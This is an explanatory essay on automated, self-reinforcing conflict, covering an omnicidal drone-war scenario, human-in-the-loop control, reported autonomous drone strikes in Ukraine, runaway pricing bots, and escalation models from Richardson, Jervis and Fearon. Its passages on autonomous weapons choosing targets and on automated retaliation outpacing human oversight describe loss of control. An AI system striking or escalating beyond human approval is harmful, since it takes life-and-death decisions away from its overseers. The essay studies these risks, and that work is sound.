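# Automated conflict that feeds itself: why it may not stop, and how humans can keep control of it

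## What automated, self-reinforcing conflict is

In automated, self-reinforcing conflict, opposing sides let machines carry out some of their responses, and each response tends to provoke another. War is the main example. Armies now use software to find targets, steer weapons and, in a few reported cases, choose whom to strike. Trading programs, cyber defences and software agents can fall into the same pattern. Such an exchange may grow faster than people can follow and continue after they want it to stop.

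Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, describe a conflict that is both automated and self-reinforcing in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The paper collects ways in which AI could lead to the killing of all or almost all humans. In their scenario, robots take over much of mining, manufacturing, farming and defence, so states need less from one another and trade loses its value as a tool of diplomacy. Each state prepares for war, which raises tensions and leads to more preparations. Armies adopt drones because they put fewer soldiers at risk and cost less. Human operators command the fleets at first, but AI systems take over almost all control as the fleets grow to tens of millions of drones acting in sync.

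The conflict starts with red lines, acts that a state has said it will answer with force. Leaders who want to look tough in negotiations tighten their defence policies and write them into their drones' instructions. When an opponent crosses a line, the fleet attacks at once, without anyone having to decide. The automated policies are narrow at first, but the counterattacks are excessive, so the response to a small violation crosses a more serious red line on the other side, whose fleet then responds in turn. Leaders who want to reverse the process find it difficult, and trying makes them look weak to their own public. More automated conflicts break out, and the machines keep fighting as people die, until a global war has killed almost everyone.

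Critch and Tsimerman present this as a possible scenario that people can work to avoid, not as a forecast, and they give it no date or probability. It also rests on assumptions that could prove false. Each reply has to be larger than the act it answers, since an exchange of shrinking replies would die down. Leaders have to be unable or unwilling to change the orders. The fleets also need energy, parts and replacements that arrive without human labour, so the scenario depends as much on the automated mines and factories at the start of the story as on the weapons.

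### Conflict, escalation and feedback

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, uses "conflict" more broadly than to mean a fight or quarrel. It covers cases in which agents with different goals fail to cooperate, and the outcome could have been better for at least one party without being worse for any other. If two states fight over a province and the border ends up where it began, both could have had the same border without the deaths. Two purchasing programs that deadlock over a contract both their owners want are also in conflict, though no one is hurt. The report distinguishes conflict from miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to work together, and from collusion, where agents cooperate in a setting, such as a market, that is meant to keep them competing.

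Such a broad definition allows evidence from markets and software to inform the study of war, where evidence is much thinner. But it also covers both a stalled purchase and an artillery duel, and a finding about the first may not apply to the second.

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, such as the use of heavier weapons or a spread to more territory, kinds of target or participants. It is usually pictured as a ladder. The best-known version, from *On Escalation* (1965) by the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, has 44 rungs, from an "ostensible crisis" through diplomatic gestures, shows of force and limited nuclear use to "spasm or insensate war". Kahn grouped the rungs and put thresholds between the groups, such as the first use of nuclear weapons. States can skip rungs, and they can climb down. Kahn meant the ladder as an aid to thinking about choices, and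 it is based on the assumption that somebody pauses on each rung to consider the next. With hard-coded red lines, a conflict still has rungs, but nobody pauses on them.

The climb in the scenario comes from positive feedback, in which an effect strengthens its own cause, so that change grows. ("Positive" here doesn't mean good.) When a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker, for example, the speaker's sound enters the microphone, comes out louder and enters again. In negative feedback, an effect weakens its own cause. A thermostat cuts the heating as the room warms, and the temperature settles. Real conflicts contain both kinds. An attack provokes a reply, but it also uses up ammunition, money and lives, which makes the next attack harder to mount. Whether the exchange grows or fades depends on how large each reply is relative to the act it answers, and on how strongly the restraints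 work as the fighting gets worse. Hammond and colleagues list feedback loops among the general hazards of systems that adapt to one another, whatever the systems were built for.

### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers describe the human role in an automated system by a person's position relative to its loop of sensing, deciding and acting. A human is in the loop if the system cannot act until they approve. A human is on the loop if the system acts by itself while they watch and can veto an action under way, as with a ship's defensive gun that fires on incoming missiles unless an officer stops it. A human is out of the loop if they can neither approve nor veto an action in time. An officer who needs thirty seconds to understand an alert but has only ten in which to veto the action is therefore out of the loop, even if regulations classify the officer as on it.

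Weapons with no human in the loop are not new. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations gives the example of a landmine, which explodes when someone steps on it, in AFP's *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026). In the same article, Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy says newer weapons differ because they can select a target that nobody fixed beforehand and adapt to their surroundings. Governments disagree about how much human control to require. France holds that a human must stay in the decision-making loop. The United States asks for "appropriate levels" of human judgement over the use of force, a phrase that Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes as ambiguous, especially where jamming cuts the link between operator and weapon.

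The three positions apply to decisions more than to machines. One drone flight involves deciding to launch, choosing an area, choosing a target and making the final approach, and a person may be in the loop for some of these steps and out of it for the rest. Much of the disagreement over whether a weapon is "autonomous" comes from people looking at different steps.

### Two ways to lose control

The scenario combines two failures that can occur separately. In the first, automated replies build on each other so quickly that the damage is done before anyone understands what is happening. Writers on automated warfare call this a "flash war", by analogy with the "flash crash" in financial markets. The second is a slow conflict that might last for years. Leaders have time to stop it but feel little pressure to do so, because machines do most of the fighting, few of their own citizens die, and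 the exhaustion that normally pushes governments to negotiate is weak or absent.

Fast runaways and slow conflicts are different failures of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires, among other things, a working cycle of sensing, decision and intervention, the capacity to deal with obstacles, and the ability to set new goals when the old ones no longer serve. A fast runaway breaks the cycle because the intervention comes too late. In a slow conflict the cycle may work well, but the goal has not been reset, and the fleets are still pursuing an objective that their governments would not choose today. Pausing the machines for an hour could restore control in a fast runaway, but it would do little in a slow conflict because there was already enough time to intervene.

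Control also has levels in this account, and is relative to a particular person or group. A local commander might lose control of a border clash while the government keeps control of the war, or the reverse.

Neither failure requires an AI system with aims of its own. Chin and colleagues argue that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, and through systems far less capable than a superintelligence. Public discussion of "loss of control" usually concerns an AI that does have its own aims, escapes supervision and works against people. Critch and Tsimerman make the same distinction by sorting their scenarios by who, if anyone, intends to kill, with a separate category for AI systems that form the intention themselves. The drones in their story follow instructions, and they put the drone war under states because the governments meant to use lethal force, even though they never meant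 it to go so far.

Every fleet in the scenario would pass a safety test that checks whether it obeys its owner. Hammond and colleagues make the general point that aligning AI agents with the people they act for does not prevent conflict if those people's interests diverge. The danger comes from how two obedient systems interact, so testing either one alone will not reveal it.

### How far automation had gone by late 2026

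In the best-documented form of battlefield autonomy, a person still chooses the target. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test flight that its reporter watched outside Kyiv. The pilot steered a small drone, selected a moving car on a video monitor and let go of the stick once the drone had locked on. The onboard computer flies roughly the last 500 metres. The manufacturer values this because a drone that steers itself is hard to jam, and Ukraine's government is buying the technology in large quantities. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's undated notice *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* describes a trial of drones from seven companies. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, acquire a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls, in two attempts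 out of three. Six companies passed. The ministry counts more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems in use for strikes and reports a tenfold rise in successful AI-guided hits since the start of the year. It maintains that a human still decides whether to strike.

Two reported incidents go further, and the evidence for them is of quite different quality.

The earlier one took place near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in eastern Ukraine around the middle of 2024, and New Scientist made it public on 10 June 2026. Later press accounts trace back to that article, which relies on one man, the Ukrainian drone developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, for its account of the test. He says a military unit launched ten quadcopters that flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to a "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched the area and attacked what it found. The drones had no link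 to an operator and sent back no video. Two details in Glavnoe.in.ua's *No operator and no communication* affect how far the claim can be trusted. Kokhanovskyy was not present, and the count of "a couple of soldiers and one truck" comes from piloted drones that flew over afterwards.

Small Wars Journal notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Kokhanovskyy called it a one-off that nobody extended, and according to dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians*, he blames existing restrictions. Defence industry sources told New Scientist that Ukraine bars the use of AI in the final stage of attacks on people. Some later writing, such as the opinion article *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026), treats the deaths of at least two soldiers as settled fact. The deaths are plausible because the technology exists, but the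 public evidence for them is a second-hand statement by a drone manufacturer with a commercial interest in the claim.

The second incident, which left wreckage, took place on 6 July 2026, when Russian drones struck a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, one of them a 19-year-old student. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the New York Times investigation. Ukrainian investigators found cameras but no antennas, and the group of about six drones had sent out no radio signals. The investigators also found an unencrypted commercial Nvidia minicomputer, which held terrain images for navigation and code that showed what kinds of object the drone had learned to recognise and attack. They infer that an operator sent the drone towards the station and that the drone then picked its own final target, perhaps the propane tanks. Reporters saw and photographed the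 remains of two such drones, but the article does not show the remains of the one that killed the three people. The technical reading also comes from Ukrainian experts and officials, who belong to one side of the war. Even so, the evidence is much firmer than anything public about Bakhmut, and it shows that a person chose the place and that the drone very probably chose the target.

In both incidents, one side sent machines against people, and people decided what happened next, so neither was an exchange between automated systems. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) describes an engagement that looks closer to the scenario, because Russia met the 28 ground robots with drones and the drones won. But an assault without soldiers can still have remote operators, and when people control the machines on both sides, the fight is still between people.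 On the public record of this war, a loop in which one side's software triggers the other's is still a prediction. Small Wars Journal explicitly predicts that if one side fields swarms that need no approval, others will feel compelled to automate their defences, making a battlefield "flash crash" more likely.

Human judgement may be declining faster in military offices than at the front. On 20 October 2026 Robin Geiss, director of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), told journalists in New York that AI was "on track to crowding out human decision-making" in military affairs. UN News' *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare* (2026) reports his reasons. He said armed forces are using AI more for intelligence analysis, target identification, drone operation and cyberattack, which reduces the role of human judgement even in the nuclear domain. The time between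 finding a target and striking it is also getting shorter, and many of the systems are opaque, which in his view raises the risk of error, miscalculation and unintended escalation. Geiss gave no measurements to support his warning, but the war in Iran provides a rough one.

US forces used the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform, to help identify targets there during the airstrikes of February to April 2026, according to the Arms Control Association (2026). Rickli told AFP that the Americans engaged as many as 1,000 targets a day. At that rate, one officer approving every target around the clock would have had about 86 seconds for each. Many officers share such work, so the actual time per target was certainly longer, but nobody has published it. Under the definition above, an operator who simply rubber-stamps the machine's recommendations is still in the loop. De Roucy-Rochegonde asked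 in the same AFP article what supervision would ensure that operators exercise real judgement instead.

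## How a feedback loop turns a small clash into a large one

The response gain, r, is the size of a reply divided by the size of the act it answers. Suppose a border patrol fires a shell, an act of size 1, and every reply is 0.8 times as large as the act before it. The replies measure 0.8, 0.64, 0.51 and so on. The total violence, counting the first shell, is 1 + r + r² + r³ + …, which equals 1/(1 − r) when r is below 1. The total is 5 when r = 0.8 and 100 when r = 0.99, so an exchange can do a hundred times the damage of the first act even if every reply is smaller than the act before it.

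When the gain r is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit. At r = 1.1, each reply is only a tenth larger than the last, which an observer might hardly notice, but the replies double in size about every 7.3 steps. The fiftieth is about 117 times as large as the original act.

Whether an exchange grows or fades depends on the two sides' gains multiplied together. If one side answers every act with 1.5 times as much and the other with 0.6 times as much, each round is 0.9 times the size of the one before, and the exchange dies down. A restrained side can therefore keep a clash from growing even when the other side is aggressive. One side can also turn a fading exchange into a growing one by raising its own gain, even if its opponent keeps responding in the same proportion as before.

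### Two pricing rules and a book about flies

In April 2011, the price of a new copy of the out-of-print developmental biology book *The Making of a Fly* reached $23,698,655.93 on Amazon. The biologist Michael Eisen followed the listings because his laboratory wanted a spare copy. His account, archived in the AI Incident Database as *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), traces the price to two sellers who let software set their prices.

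Once a day the seller "profnath" set its price to 0.9983 times that of its competitor, "bordeebook". Some hours later bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Each daily round therefore multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, enough to double them every 2.9 days. Starting from the $3,536,675.57 that Eisen recorded early on, eight such rounds give a price within $50 of the peak he saw.

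Each rule made sense by itself. Profnath presumably had the book and wanted to be the cheapest seller by a small margin. Eisen guesses that bordeebook had no copy, relied on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer, and charged enough to buy profnath's copy and resell it. Neither program had an upper limit, and raising a price cost the sellers nothing, so no restraint grew stronger as the price rose. Bordeebook's large markup affected only how fast the price climbed, since any markup above about 0.17% would have kept it climbing.

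On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23. Bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97, again 1.27059 times as much. Eisen concluded that somebody had noticed, though he did not know who. A change on one side was enough to bring both prices down, because bordeebook's rule tracked its competitor's price down as well as up. Nobody recorded where the climb started, but if it began at about $100 and kept that pace, the two businesses went some 52 days without looking at the listing.

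### Richardson's equations

In war, unlike bookselling, replies cost something, and the cost holds them back. The British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson built this into a model of arms races. He was a Quaker who served with an ambulance unit in the First World War and began during it to describe the causes of war in equations, as Smith (2020) recounts in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*. For two countries with arms levels x and y, the model is:

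dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two countries' arms grow. The terms on the right are as follows:

- ky and lx are the reactions. The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each country builds in answer to the arms of the other.
- ax and by are what Richardson called fatigue, the drag that a country's own arms place on further building.
- g and h are grievances, which push a country to arm whatever the other side has. They are negative if the country is content.

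Arms stop changing when both rates are zero, which happens at x = (ky + g)/a and y = (lx + h)/b. Substituting one into the other gives the balance point:

x₀ = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl)

y₀ = (ah + lg)/(ab − kl)

If both countries have grievances, these levels are positive only when ab is greater than kl. To find out whether the balance would last, take each country's distance from it, X = x − x₀ and Y = y − y₀. The grievances drop out, leaving dX/dt = kY − aX and dY/dt = lX − bY. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes from Florida State University, combines these into a single equation whose solutions grow or shrink as e^(λt), where

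λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0

Both roots are real, with sum −(a + b) and product ab − kl. If ab > kl, both roots are negative, so any disturbance dies away. If ab < kl, one root is positive and a disturbance grows exponentially.

This is the response gain in another form. The ratio k/a is how much the first country's arms eventually rise for each extra unit the second country holds, and l/b is the second country's equivalent response to the first. The condition ab > kl means the product of the two ratios is below 1.

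Some numbers make the consequences easier to see. Let both countries have k = 0.9 and g = 1, and start with no arms. Only the fatigue coefficient a varies:

| Fatigue (a) | Arms after 2 time units | Arms after 20 time units | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.8 | 8.6 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 1.9 | 12.6 | 20 |
| 0.80 | 2.2 | 63.9 | none |

Cutting fatigue by 5%, from 1 to 0.95, doubles the level at which both sides settle. If fatigue is 0.9 or lower, they never settle. At 0.8, the pace of building doubles about every 7 time units for as long as the equations hold. Weakening a brake can therefore raise the level at which a race settles or keep it from settling at all. These outcomes are hard to tell apart early on. After 2 time units, the race with fatigue at 0.8 has reached a level only about a fifth higher than the race that settles at 10.

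Exponential growth cannot continue forever in the real world. Richardson thought it could end in war, and Smith adds that in principle it could end in bankruptcy instead. In *A critique of the Richardson equations* (2017), Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues suggest reading the unstable case as a climb towards a threshold where the nature of the conflict changes and open fighting begins.

An arms race does not require grievances. Suppose k = 0.9 and a = 0.8, but both countries are content, with g and h at −1. The balance point is now at 10 and is unstable, so the countries disarm if both start below it and race if both start above it. A single incident that pushes both past 10 can start a race that continues after the incident, even though neither wanted anything from the other. Richardson suspected that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is defensiveness, or in his terms, that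 they mistake k and l for g and h.

Smith notes that three countries can form an unstable group even when each pair is stable. For instance, if each country reacts to another with strength k = 0.6 and has fatigue a = 1, any two countries settle down. When three countries all react to each other, each one's combined reaction is 1.2, which exceeds its fatigue, and all three enter an arms race. A third party can also calm a conflict. Beckmann and colleagues give the example of a peacekeeping force that gets more involved as fighting increases and lowers the aggression of both sides.

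### What raises the gain

Governments seldom choose a gain above 1, but they can reach it by misreading each other's defences. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes how a state's efforts to protect itself often make others less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy that could do so could also seize German colonies and cut off German trade. When Germany built its own fleet before the First World War, Britain thought it could only be meant for attack. Jervis thought the British were half right about the German fleet but often overlooked the threat their own posed.

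The American political scientist Robert Jervis called the resulting process the spiral model. *The "Spiral Model" vs. The "Deterrence Model"*, a set of notes for a 2017 course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), sets out the steps. One side punishes the other, expecting it to behave better, but the other side becomes frightened or angry and behaves worse. The first side concludes that its punishment was too mild and applies more. Each side believes that circumstances forced it to act as it did, so it sees the other's hostility as unprovoked malice. As a result, two parties with minor differences can end up at war.

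Better information would help in that case, but it would not always be enough. *Three Types of Spirals*, by the political scientist Stephen Van Evera, distinguishes spirals based on mistakes from those in which both sides fully understand the situation. In the second kind, a state knows that its measures threaten its neighbour and will probably provoke a hostile response, but it sees no other way to be safe, so more accurate sensors or better analysis would not stop the spiral.

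Assuming the worst can also produce a high gain. States often cannot infer an opponent's intentions from its forces, and Jervis observed that they then tend to expect the worst. Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, objected that this is bad reasoning, because an ambiguous act carries no new information and so should not change a state's estimate of its opponent. He also argued that policies based on the worst case can be needlessly provocative. His objection to the inference is sound, but it does not show that states avoid making it. Jervis's argument suggests that they are most likely to make it when a first strike could destroy them, since they may then feel they have to act on an ambiguous sign. A state that can survive a surprise attack has time to wait and need not match every move.

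An automated system has to do something when the evidence is unclear, so its designers must choose a default. If the default is to assume hostility, the system responds to a stray drone as it would to an attack. Even a modest bias can make a clash grow. Suppose both sides want exchanges to fade, so each designs its system to answer with 0.8 times the harm it believes it has suffered, but the software overstates each attack by 30%. Each reply is then 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04 times as large as the attack it answers, so the exchange grows.

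Rules meant to win each exchange raise the loop's gain directly. Before the First World War, Britain's policy was to keep a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined, so whenever either rival built a ship, the policy required Britain to build one too. Only one country can satisfy such a rule. If two opponents each insist on being 10% stronger than the other, no pair of force sizes will satisfy both.

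In a variant of Richardson's model, whether the two forces settle depends on what each side aims for. Each side reacts to the gap between the forces instead of to the other's total, so that dx/dt = K(y − x) − ax + g, where K is the strength of the reaction, and likewise for y. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* shows that this version always settles, however strongly the two sides react. Richardson thought it an inadequate description because arms races do occur. But if each side aims for superiority, with a target of m times the other's force, it reacts to m·y − x, and the forces may not settle. With K = 1 and a = 0.1 on both sides, they settle if m is below 1.1 and grow without limit if it is above. Two systems programmed to stay 15% ahead of each other would therefore escalate in this model, even though they would settle if programmed only to keep level.

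Lowering the gain also has risks. The MIT notes contrast the spiral model with a deterrence model, in which concessions cause conflict because the other side sees them as weakness and demands more. Which model applies depends largely on whether the opponent is an aggressor and knows it. Forgiving response rules, which answer an attack with less harm than it caused, are therefore safer against a frightened opponent than against one that is testing how far it can go.

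### How well the equations fit real arms races

Richardson tested his model on the defence budgets of France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. Their combined spending rose from £199.2 million in 1909 to £289.0 million in 1913, with yearly increases of £5.6, £10.1, £23.8 and £50.3 million. If the two alliances are alike, the model predicts that the yearly increase plotted against total spending will form a straight line with a slope of k − a. Richardson found a "marvelously good fit", with a slope of about 0.73 a year. This is well above zero, so in the model Europe was in the unstable case, with increases roughly doubling every year.

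However, the test used only four data points, and exponential growth can have more than one cause. Smith points out that spending would rise in the same way if each country's own arms industry were pushing it up, or if both sides were responding to a third country. The German scholar Dieter Senghaas thought that domestic pressures mostly drove national armaments policy.

Later tests have mostly gone against the model. Its best support comes from India and Pakistan, where researchers found fairly stable reactions between the two military budgets from 1962 to 1997. That pattern seems to have broken down afterwards, around the time both countries became nuclear powers. For Greece and Turkey, Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith (2005) found in *Is there an Arms Race between Greece and Turkey?* that the two budgets were linked over the long run, but not in the way Richardson's equations predict. Dunne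 and Smith (2007) give a general explanation for such results in *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races*. They argue that theory gives little reason to expect the model's coefficients to stay constant over time, and that the evidence largely confirms they do not.

Those studies concern peacetime budgets. Beckmann and colleagues tested the model on the war between Ethiopia and Eritrea from 1998 to 2000. To measure each side's accumulated hostility, they added up scores from a database of news events that rates each act by how hostile or cooperative it is. In Richardson's model, a country's own level of hostility should help to predict what it does next, because fatigue pulls it back. They found no sign of this before, during or after the war. The fighting came in three large peaks, each a major campaign, and the rainy season interrupted it. Beckmann and colleagues concluded that the equations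 are of limited use for a shooting war.

Their results damage the idea of a feedback loop less than that conclusion suggests. In all three periods, each side's daily acts helped to predict the other's, and the data did not show the war slowing down by itself as hostility built up. This is weak evidence, since events on the same battlefield will be related whoever is reacting to whom, and news reports are a crude measure of hostility. But it gives no support to the assumption that wars slow down in this way.

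*Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025) examined 161 countries over 75 years and found no rise in conflict in the years just after military spending went up. Ten years after a 12% increase, conflict was about 2% less likely than average, with a fall of 3.6% for democracies and a rise of 0.84% for autocracies. Most of the conflicts in the data are civil wars, and the paper found no significant effect in either direction on direct fighting between pairs of states. This is good evidence against the claim that arming generally provokes war. It is weaker evidence about runaway exchanges, which may be too rare to show up in an average and which involve replies to particular acts, not annual budgets.

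### Whether fixed rules fit better

The most serious objection to the equations is that governments anticipate the other side's response, bargain, bluff and change their minds. Richardson knew this, and wrote that his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". *The Prisoner's Dilemma and Regime-Switching in the Greek-Turkish Arms Race* (Sola, Spagnolo and Smith, 2000) addresses the objection by modelling Greece and Turkey as players in a repeated game, each choosing high or low military spending. But foresight doesn't necessarily remove the pattern the equations describe. Smith cites work by the economist Michael Intriligator, who derived equations like Richardson's from the best strategies of two sides in a nuclear war.

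The objection is much weaker for machines that follow fixed rules. Historical arms races fit the model badly largely because their coefficients change over time. In the Amazon case the coefficients stayed constant, so Eisen could predict the next price to five significant digits. A military planner who knew both sides' rules could multiply the gains together before deploying anything and see whether the product was above 1. In practice, the planner would know only their own side's rule, and the opponent would have good reason to hide the other.

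Fixed rules do not always have a fixed gain, though, and Richardson's straight-line reactions leave out this possibility. The drones in Critch and Tsimerman's scenario ignore anything short of a red line and respond with great force to anything beyond it. Their gain is zero for small incidents and may be far above 1 for slightly larger ones, so months of quiet along a border would be very little evidence of how they would respond if someone crossed the line.

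People can also rewrite the rules their software follows, as someone at profnath apparently did. The bookseller had weeks to notice the problem, but people had only minutes to respond to the trading programs in the Flash Crash of 2010. Some software doesn't follow fixed rules, and an AI system that plans ahead might hold back because it foresees its opponent's reply, or strike harder for the same reason. Its gain wouldn't be written in any line of code, so its owners would have to estimate it from how the system behaves against an opponent.

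## What normally ends a conflict, and what automation removes

Richardson's fatigue term combines everything that restrains a country into one number. In a real war, the restraints are separate. Citizens turn against the losses, soldiers wear out, money and equipment run short, and each side learns from the fighting what it can expect to gain by continuing. Automation weakens some of these restraints a great deal and others hardly at all.

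### Casualties and public support

The clearest evidence that casualties restrain a government comes from American opinion polls. Mueller (2005), in *The Iraq Syndrome*, compared the wars in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq. In all three, public support was broad at the start and fell as American deaths mounted, steeply at first as reluctant supporters dropped away, then more slowly. By early 2005, after about 1,500 American combat deaths in Iraq, more than half of respondents called the war a mistake. In Vietnam, opinion reached that point around the Tet offensive of 1968, when nearly 20,000 American soldiers had died. Mueller attributes the difference to Americans thinking less was at stake in Iraq.

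Only American deaths had this effect. American opinion barely responded to Iraqi deaths, which some estimates put at 100,000 or more. Automation therefore weakens this brake more directly than any other, because it removes the deaths that the home public responds to. Support falls fastest with the early losses, so an army that halved its casualties would still lose much of its public support, while one that kept them near zero might lose very little.

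In *Success Matters* (2005), Feaver, Gelpi and Reifler disagree with Mueller about the cause. They concluded from existing polls and their own that people tolerate casualties if they think the war is right and, above all, if they expect it to succeed. Mueller replies that Americans have accepted failure calmly. Ronald Reagan withdrew from Lebanon in 1984 after a bomb had killed 241 Americans there, and easily won re-election a few months later. This disagreement matters less for automated war, because both sides are explaining how a public reacts to the deaths of its own soldiers, and few soldiers die when machines fight in their place.

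In survey experiments reported in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2015), James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke likewise found that American respondents were more willing to support force when drones would carry it out than when ground troops would. These results measure support for starting a conflict, and don't show how long the same people would tolerate an automated war that went on for years and achieved nothing.

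Russia shows that a government can weaken the pressure that casualties create to end a war, even without automation. Erixson and Hammar (2024), in *How Has the War in Ukraine Affected Russian Sentiments?*, found that support for the war had held up despite the casualties, which they attribute to selective recruitment and financial compensation. By September 2025, monitors had documented the deaths of more than 125,000 Russian soldiers, according to Meduza's *Nearly one in three Russians say they know someone killed fighting* (2025). Half of the Moscow residents polled that August said the war had not affected them at all.

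CSIS's *Russian Attitudes Are Shifting as the War's Effects Come Home* reports that Russians who had personally experienced hardships such as curfews or shortages of medicine were about 1.5 times as likely to favour withdrawal and negotiations. Support for peace talks across the country reached 66% in August 2025, the highest of the war, but the war continued. Public opinion is a weak restraint on a government that the public cannot remove, so automation removes less restraint in such countries.

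### A lost machine provokes less than a lost crew

Casualties also put a government under pressure to avenge its soldiers, and that pressure is much lower when it loses only a machine. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, calls the result "remote-controlled restraint".

The evidence comes from wargames that work like a controlled experiment. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg explained in War on the Rocks that he ran nearly identical games at the same time, in which an opponent shot down one of the players' aircraft. Some players learned that it was a drone and others that it had a crew. *The Remote Revolution*, Boston University's account of a talk by Lin-Greenberg, reports that the players were senior military officers, that none of the teams that lost a drone proposed retaliatory strikes, and that every team that lost a crewed aircraft chose to retaliate.

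Iran's shootdown of an American Global Hawk, a large and expensive surveillance drone, on 20 June 2019 fits the pattern. Relations were already very tense, but no wider war followed. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) credits this to nobody being on board. That is plausible, but a single incident can't rule out other reasons for holding back. The wargames also have limits. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more* (2019) raises the question of whether Chinese or Russian officers would react to a shootdown in the same way.

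If the finding holds, automation makes clashes more common but less likely to grow. Leaders use drones in disputes where they would not risk a pilot, but they respond more mildly when a drone is lost, which lowers the response gain. In MIT Security Studies Program's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, Lin-Greenberg describes drones as adding new rungs to the escalation ladder, because the loss of a drone is less serious than a pilot's death.

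The officers held back because they judged a machine to be worth less than a life. In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, the drones reply before anyone makes that judgement. The wargames are therefore reassuring about unmanned aircraft under human command, but much less so about automated retaliation, unless its designers write the same restraint into the rules.

### Machines do not get tired

Armies can lose the will to fight before their governments do. In 1917, so many Russian soldiers deserted or refused orders that the country could hardly have stayed in the First World War. Drones cannot desert, and although the technicians who charge and repair them get tired, far fewer people have to keep going for the fighting to continue. Automation clearly weakens this limit on war, though it is hard to know how much that matters. Beckmann and colleagues, for instance, found no sign that accumulated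 hostility slowed the war between Ethiopia and Eritrea.

Tired soldiers can also make a war worse. *Ghost in the Machine* (Ferguson, Texas National Security Review, 2025) describes the American company that carried out the My Lai massacre in March 1968. In its first three months in Vietnam, mines, booby traps and snipers had killed four of its men and wounded 38, and the enemy avoided open battles in which the survivors could hit back. The company then killed between 350 and 500 civilians. Machines feel neither exhaustion nor a wish for revenge, and nobody has measured which of the two affects the length of wars more.

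Volunteers on Wikipedia run bots, programs that make routine edits. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova et al., 2017) studied 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010 and counted reverts, edits that undo someone else's. On the English edition, a bot reverted another bot 105 times on average over the ten years, while a human reverted another human three times. Bots designed to help appeared to have fought each other for a decade without their owners stepping in, which once seemed to be direct evidence that machines keep fighting because they don't tire.

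Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker reanalysed these encounters in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2017), reading the edits in context as well as counting them. They found that the overwhelming majority were routine and often cooperative work. For example, when people rename an article, bots update the pages that redirect to it. If somebody later changes the name back, a bot has to undo those updates, which the log records as a revert even though no bots were in conflict.

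The Wikipedia bots are therefore poor evidence for endless machine conflict. For people overseeing automated forces, the practical lesson is that counting how often machines undo each other's work can badly overstate hostility. Even the bots' real disputes did not escalate, because each revert only restored the page and was no larger than the one before.

### What the fighting teaches each side

Most wars between states end in a negotiated settlement, as do perhaps a third of civil wars, according to Fearon's *Fighting rather than bargaining*. This is puzzling, because both sides would have been better off agreeing to the same terms before fighting. Most later work on how wars end builds on the model of this puzzle in Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995).

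Two states, A and B, dispute something worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and the war causes losses of c_A to A and c_B to B. A can expect p − c_A from fighting, and B can expect 1 − p − c_B. Both would prefer a deal to war if it gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B. This bargaining range is c_A + c_B wide, which equals the two states' combined losses from the war.

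In Fearon's example, two states are dividing $100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and war costs each of them $20. Fighting is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each side, so both prefer any split that gives each of them between $30 and $70. If automation cut the cost of war to $2, fighting would be worth $48 to each side, and both would prefer a split only if it gave each of them between $48 and $52. The range of splits that both prefer to war would shrink from $40 to $4.

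A narrow bargaining range still contains a deal, but a small disagreement about who would win can eliminate it. Suppose two states are dividing $100, and each believes it has a 55% chance of winning the whole amount in a war. If war costs each state $20, each will accept anything above $35, so they can find a division that satisfies both. If war costs each only $2, each wants at least $53, and no division of $100 can satisfy both.

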